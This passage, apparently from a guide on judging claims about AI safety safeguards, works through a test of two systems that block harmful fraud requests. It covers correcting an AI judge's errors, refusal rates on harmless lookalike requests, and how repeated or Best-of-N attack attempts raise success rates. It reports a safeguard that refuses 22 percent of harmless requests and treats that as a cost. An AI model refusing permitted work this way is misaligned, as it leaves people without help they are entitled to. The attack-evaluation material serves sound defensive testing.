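Very small tests gain less from pairing. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents respect the limits of their authority, uses the exact paired test on 45 scenarios. That test can't give a significant result unless the two systems' results differ on at least six scenarios, so with 45 scenarios it can't confirm a lead of less than 13 points. *SudoBench* also reports a "noise fraction", which is 0 if all the differences point the same way and 0.5 if they cancel out. In the table's second row, the noise fraction would be 8 out of 31, or 0.26.

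Pairing reduces only random error. If the judge is stricter with R than with X, a paired test will make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Correcting for the judge

To measure the judge's errors, the tester has people label 400 acceptable replies and 50 real failures from each system, using extra runs to collect enough failures. The judge catches 90 percent of the failures from each system, but it wrongly flags 3 percent of R's acceptable replies and 1 percent of X's, perhaps because R explains how a scam works before declining to help.

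Uneven errors like these are realistic. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which judges overestimated attack success rates three- or fourfold, depending on the model under attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites another in which measured success rates fell as replies got longer, and suggests that the judge's errors may vary with the length of the reply.

Correcting for the judge's errors gives:

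- X: (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 3.4 percent
- R: (0.07 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 4.6 percent

About 14 of R's 35 recorded failures were probably false alarms, compared with 5 of X's 20. Excluding them shrinks X's lead from 3 percentage points to 1.2.

The corrected lead is also less certain, because the tester only estimated the judge's error rates. With that uncertainty included, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, the lead is 1.2 points, plus or minus 3.9. The test therefore doesn't show which system is safer.

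Using X's error rates for both systems would have increased X's lead to 3.4 points. The same shortcut led to the wrong choice of model in Fiedler's comparison.

The 99 percent claim still fails after correcting for the judge's errors. By the method in *Noisy but Valid*, a true failure rate of 1 percent corresponds to a measured rate of 1.9 percent, or 9 to 10 flagged replies in 500. The judge flagged 20, which is too many to be consistent with the claim, even allowing for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

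The same method shows that this test could hardly have confirmed the claim either. The test would establish a rate below 1 percent only if the judge flagged at most 2 of the 500 replies. The judge's false alarms alone would average 5, so even a perfectly safe system would pass only about one time in eight.

It would be better for people to read all 55 flagged replies from X and R, which might take an afternoon. The judge has probably missed only about two real failures from each system.

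### The harmless requests

X differs most clearly from the alternatives in how often it refuses harmless requests. It gave 10 fewer harmful answers than the cheap filter but refused 85 more harmless requests, a difference of 17 percentage points, plus or minus 4.1, in the refusal rate.

Suppose the bank combines the two results into one score, as Artificial Analysis does. The bank chooses to count blocking harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones. These scores use the judge's uncorrected results.

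| System | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M with a cheap filter | 94% | 95% | 94.3 |
| R | 93% | 96% | 94.0 |
| M with X | 96% | 78% | 90.0 |
| M alone | 82% | 97% | 87.0 |

X has the best blocking rate but ranks third. The gap between the filter and R is too small to be meaningful, but X's position doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Blocking would have to count more than 6 times as much as answering for X to overtake R, and more than 8.5 times as much for X to overtake the filter. With the judge-corrected rates, blocking would have to count almost 15 times as much for X to overtake R.

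The developer could fairly object that the 500 harmless requests are lookalikes, which customers rarely send. Suppose the bank receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 2,000 are harmless lookalikes and 200 are harmful. X would refuse 440 of the lookalikes and give 8 harmful answers, compared with 100 refusals and 12 harmful answers for the filter. With X, the bank would refuse 340 more harmless requests a month to prevent 4 harmful answers, which is probably a bad trade for phishing emails.

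### Ten tries instead of one

The tester sent each request once, but a fraudster can try again. For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan's tracker similarly reports the chance that an attack succeeds "within one attempt".

If every request had a 4 percent chance of success on each try, and the tries were independent, 33.5 percent of requests would succeed at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.96¹⁰). But real requests aren't equally hard. Suppose that 10 of the 500 always succeed against X, 50 succeed a fifth of the time, and the other 440 never do. The average is still 4 percent per try, but only about 11 percent of requests succeed within ten tries, because most of the extra tries are spent on requests that have already succeeded or never will.

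If someone only repeats the same requests, the true figure is between 4 and 33.5 percent. It is 4 percent if the same 20 requests always succeed and the rest never do, and 33.5 percent if all the requests are equally hard.

Tries may also not be independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 33.5 percent. Even random changes of wording can help, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* recommends one such attack, Best-of-N, as a stronger baseline than plain repetition.

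### The verdict

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| X blocks 99 percent of harmful requests | Contradicted for these requests, of which X blocked about 96 or 97 percent |
| R blocks 85 percent | Contradicted, since R blocked between 93 and 95 percent |
| X is safer than R | Not established, because the lead could be due to chance and the judge's errors |
| X makes M safer | Supported, although a cheap filter achieves most of the improvement |

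On this evidence, the bank should prefer R or the cheap filter for handling fraud, unless it considers a harmful answer many times worse than a refused customer. A paired count might show that X really blocks slightly more than the filter, but X would still refuse more than four times as many harmless requests, so the advice wouldn't change.

The developer could fairly make this claim:

In an outside test of 500 harmful requests about fraud, each sent once, architecture X cut model M's failure rate from 18 to 4 percent, as scored by an AI judge. A cheap filter cut the rate from 18 to 6 percent. The test did not establish whether X is safer than R. X refused 22 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 5 percent for the filter and 4 percent for R.

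A shorter version for marketing could be "X blocked 96 percent of harmful requests in an outside fraud test, up from 82 percent without it", which is accurate as long as the refusal rate appears next to it. FAR.AI was just as careful in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where it wrote of the two models its attacks didn't break, "That is not a certificate of safety."

### A checklist for any comparison

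| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the claim name the version, the harm, the kind of user and a number? | Ask the developer to restate it before anyone tests it |
| Is the rival the strongest current one, with its normal settings and safeguards? | Treat the lead as unproven |
| Did the tester include the same model without the architecture, and with a cheap filter? | Don't credit the architecture with the result |
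| Did someone other than the developer choose the requests and publish the plan in advance? | Ask for every comparison the developer ran |
| Would answering the requests really cause harm? Read at least ten. | Ignore the failure rate |
| Did every system get the same requests and the same number of tries? | Don't compare the rates |
| Does the report give the judge's error rates for each system separately? | Have people read the flagged replies |
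| Does the interval for the difference exclude zero and any smaller lead than the one claimed? | Say that the test did not establish the claimed lead |
| Does the report show how often each system refuses harmless lookalikes? | Assume that the winner may simply refuse more |
| Does the lead hold with a second judge and a second set of requests? | Limit the conclusion to this test |
| Did skilled testers attack each system and adapt to its replies? | Limit the conclusion to ordinary users |
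| Could the tester have published a bad result without the developer's approval? | Treat a good result as the developer's own |
| Is the tested version the one you would use? | Ask for a new test |
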